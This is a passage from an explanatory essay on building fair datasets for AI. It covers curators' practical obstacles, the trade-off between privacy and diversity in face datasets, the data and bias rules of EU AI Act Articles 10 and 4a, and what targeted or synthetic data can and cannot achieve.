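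Other projects run into many of the same problems. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. Sony also funded this work. Most of the interviewees came from North America and Europe, so their experience may not be typical of curators elsewhere.

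The difficulties began with choosing categories. Interviewees wanted fine-grained categories but often settled for coarse ones because they lacked time or data. One used "Asia" as a single category while acknowledging how varied it is. Two criticised the usual division of medical data into men and women, but curators often felt they had to follow such conventions. The curator who used "Asia" also described the difficulty of making a dataset diverse in race, geography and time of day at once: "Once you clamp on one, the other one goes away." Researchers who tried to balance 42 objects along with gender and occupation ran into the same conflict between requirements.

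Reaching people was the next obstacle. One interviewee found plenty of pictures online from India, Japan and the US but few from the Middle East or Africa. Another had trouble finding participants in very small regions, where a project might have to supply smartphones and hire local staff. Such limits also affected GeoDE, whose African photographs come mostly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa because the researchers chose countries where their vendor already had participants.

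Qualified annotators were also scarce. A curator who offered $75 or $100 an hour still struggled to recruit medical experts to label radiology images. Someone else got much better labels for buildings from people who knew the local architecture. Curators who want annotators from varied backgrounds can't always check whether they have them, because some countries forbid questions about certain personal traits, and vendors may keep workers' details and pay confidential. Even with a diverse group, the curator has to decide what to do when annotators disagree.

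Cleaning the data can then remove some of the diversity that a project paid for. One interviewee described quality filters that deleted African American and Hispanic vernacular English because it didn't look like "perfect English".

Datasets still need work after release. Some projects publish links instead of copies to avoid breaking copyright law, and their datasets shrink as the links stop working. If the missing items come mostly from one group, a balanced dataset becomes unbalanced, and the curator has to find matching replacements. Interviewees said that funders rarely pay for this work. Interviewees also had no reliable way to find out who was using their data.

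One curator doubted that anyone would train on fair datasets unless they were very large, and a few others had decided to build small test sets instead. Zhao and colleagues recommend that funders pay for maintenance and that researchers treat data work as a contribution in its own right. Both changes would help, but collecting a billion photographs with consent would still be too expensive.

### Diversity against privacy

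The more precisely a dataset describes people, the more useful it is for finding bias, but the easier those people are to identify. If only one photograph matches a given combination of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, those four facts identify the person in it.

Xiang and colleagues made FHIBE somewhat less useful to reduce this risk. They recorded participants' country of residence, height and weight, and asked about disability and pregnancy, but published only totals. A developer therefore can't use the dataset's labels to check whether a model works poorly for disabled people. The researchers also excluded children, although including them would have made the dataset more diverse. They used an image generator to paint over bystanders, number plates and other identifying details in about 10% of the photographs.

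IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset so that researchers could test models for bias. It selected a diverse set of faces from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr and labelled their features. The photographs had permissive licences, but the people in them hadn't agreed to let anyone analyse their faces. IBM faced a lawsuit under an Illinois law that protects biometric information, and it withdrew the dataset. Microsoft and Google, which had used the dataset, were sued under the same law. Alice Xiang recounts the case in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay on the obstacles to fairer AI.

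The people whose faces made the dataset diverse had no say in how it was used and received nothing in return. A photographer's licence covers the copyright in a picture, but the lawsuits were about the rights of the person shown.

The case also set a discouraging precedent for work on bias. Other collections of Flickr photographs that include people had been available for years without a court challenge, and most remained available afterwards. A company could reasonably conclude that labeling faces to measure bias was riskier than not looking for bias at all. But scraping can be expensive too. In 2021 Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under the same Illinois law over its use of face recognition to suggest tags in users' photographs. That is more than 800 times what Sony spent on vendors and fixed costs for FHIBE.

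### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some developers to address these problems. Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and separately listed uses, such as some biometric systems. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data's statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used, and developers must take account of the place and setting of that use.

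Developers must also follow suitable practices for managing data. They have to:

- document where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected it;
- state their assumptions about what the data measures;
- look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them;
- identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them.

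None of this requires equal numbers from every group, which is sensible because a 50:50 mix worked poorly for face matchers. The duty to state assumptions may matter more than the duty to use representative data. The insurance records behind the health risk scores could have represented Black patients perfectly and still have measured spending instead of illness. If developers had been required to write down their assumption that cost stands for need, they would at least have had a chance to question it.

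The article also allows developers to meet the standard by combining datasets. Chest X-rays pooled from different hospitals could satisfy that part and still let a model base its predictions on which hospital an image came from. The developer would have to catch this problem when checking for biases.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

To check for bias by ethnicity or health, a developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity or health, and EU data protection law restricts the use of that information. The AI Act originally made an exception in Article 10(5), which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved to a new Article 4a.

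Under Article 4a, developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
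4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The developer's records explain why sensitive data was necessary and why other data would not do.

The new article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models, but it doesn't require them to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that such use remain strictly necessary and clearly limited.

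These safeguards protect people, but they also prevent developers from sharing the cost of collecting data. A company that relies on Article 4a can't pass its sensitive data to others, so each company may have to collect its own. The company must also delete the data after correcting a bias, which could make it harder to check whether the bias returns in the next version. A public dataset needs a different legal basis, such as consent, which FHIBE relies on.

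Article 10 does not apply yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the separate list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Article 4a seems to apply already, because it belongs to a chapter in force since February 2025, and the regulation's preamble says developers should be able to start correcting bias before the other duties begin.

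The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Developers therefore have no official standard for how many people, and from which groups, a dataset must include to be "sufficiently representative".

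### Buying a little data where it matters

Buying a small, well-chosen set of data can be worth the money. Ramaswamy and colleagues first used the GeoDE dataset to find where existing models failed. CLIP recognised 85.8% of the objects in photographs from Europe and 78.7% of those in photographs from Africa. It recognised stoves 95% of the time in photographs from the Americas, but only 67% of the time in those from East Asia.

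Adding GeoDE images to a training set based on ImageNet improved results by 20.9% on held-out GeoDE images and by 9.0% on Dollar Street, a separate collection of photographs from households around the world. The 9.0% gain is the better guide to what another developer could expect, because workers collected the held-out GeoDE images under the same instructions as the ones used for training. The Princeton Visual AI Lab, which hosts the dataset, reports gains from adding only 1,000 to 2,000 images per region. Collecting that many images for six regions would cost between $6,500 and $13,000 at GeoDE's rate.

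The number of images a developer needs still depends on where they come from. In a test on 13 kinds of object, a model needed 3,000 GeoDE images to recognise Dollar Street objects as well as one trained on 250 Dollar Street images. For recognising GeoDE objects, training on all 4,788 available Dollar Street images worked less well than training on 250 from GeoDE. The researchers take this as a sign that each GeoDE image is more useful for training. Both results also show that a developer can save by collecting images from the setting where people will use the model.

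One weakness of paid collection is that participants who follow instructions tend to produce tidy pictures. People in FHIBE are usually near the camera and in the centre of the frame. FHIBE scored 70 on a measure of visual variety, while three datasets collected without their subjects' consent scored 86 to 151. Two earlier datasets collected with consent scored 29 and 42. Many models did better on FHIBE than on web images, so a good result on FHIBE may overstate how well a model would work elsewhere.

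### Generating the missing examples

One of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees objected that synthetic data is "still the same underlying data distribution", although it appears to avoid the expense and the consent forms. A developer could, for example, ask an image generator for a thousand pictures of female pilots instead of looking for a thousand female pilots.

That objection is partly right. A developer can change how often a group appears with a label by asking the generator for more examples of a rare combination. But the generator can't reliably supply information that was missing from its own training data, such as how a skin cancer looks on dark skin if that data included hardly any examples. Synthetic data should therefore be more useful against association bias than against a shortage of examples.

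Hirota and colleagues' success with generated men and women in COCO photographs fits this distinction. They changed only the person in each real photograph, so the scenes kept their natural variety. Such edits can still fail to change the intended cue, as they often did in Alavi's car pictures.

Generating pictures from scratch is also difficult because someone has to specify every kind of face, body, garment and home. Anything they don't think of will be missing or will follow the generator's defaults. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall* compares this to asking an artist to draw all of humanity. An artist might vary skin tone and facial features but give everyone similar clothes and a middle-class American living room.

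Synthetic data doesn't necessarily settle the question of consent either, since many image generators learned from pictures that developers scraped from the web without asking. A developer who trains a model on generated faces would also still need real photographs, collected with consent, to test whether the model works on people, because a generator and a model that learned from similar pictures may have the same gaps.
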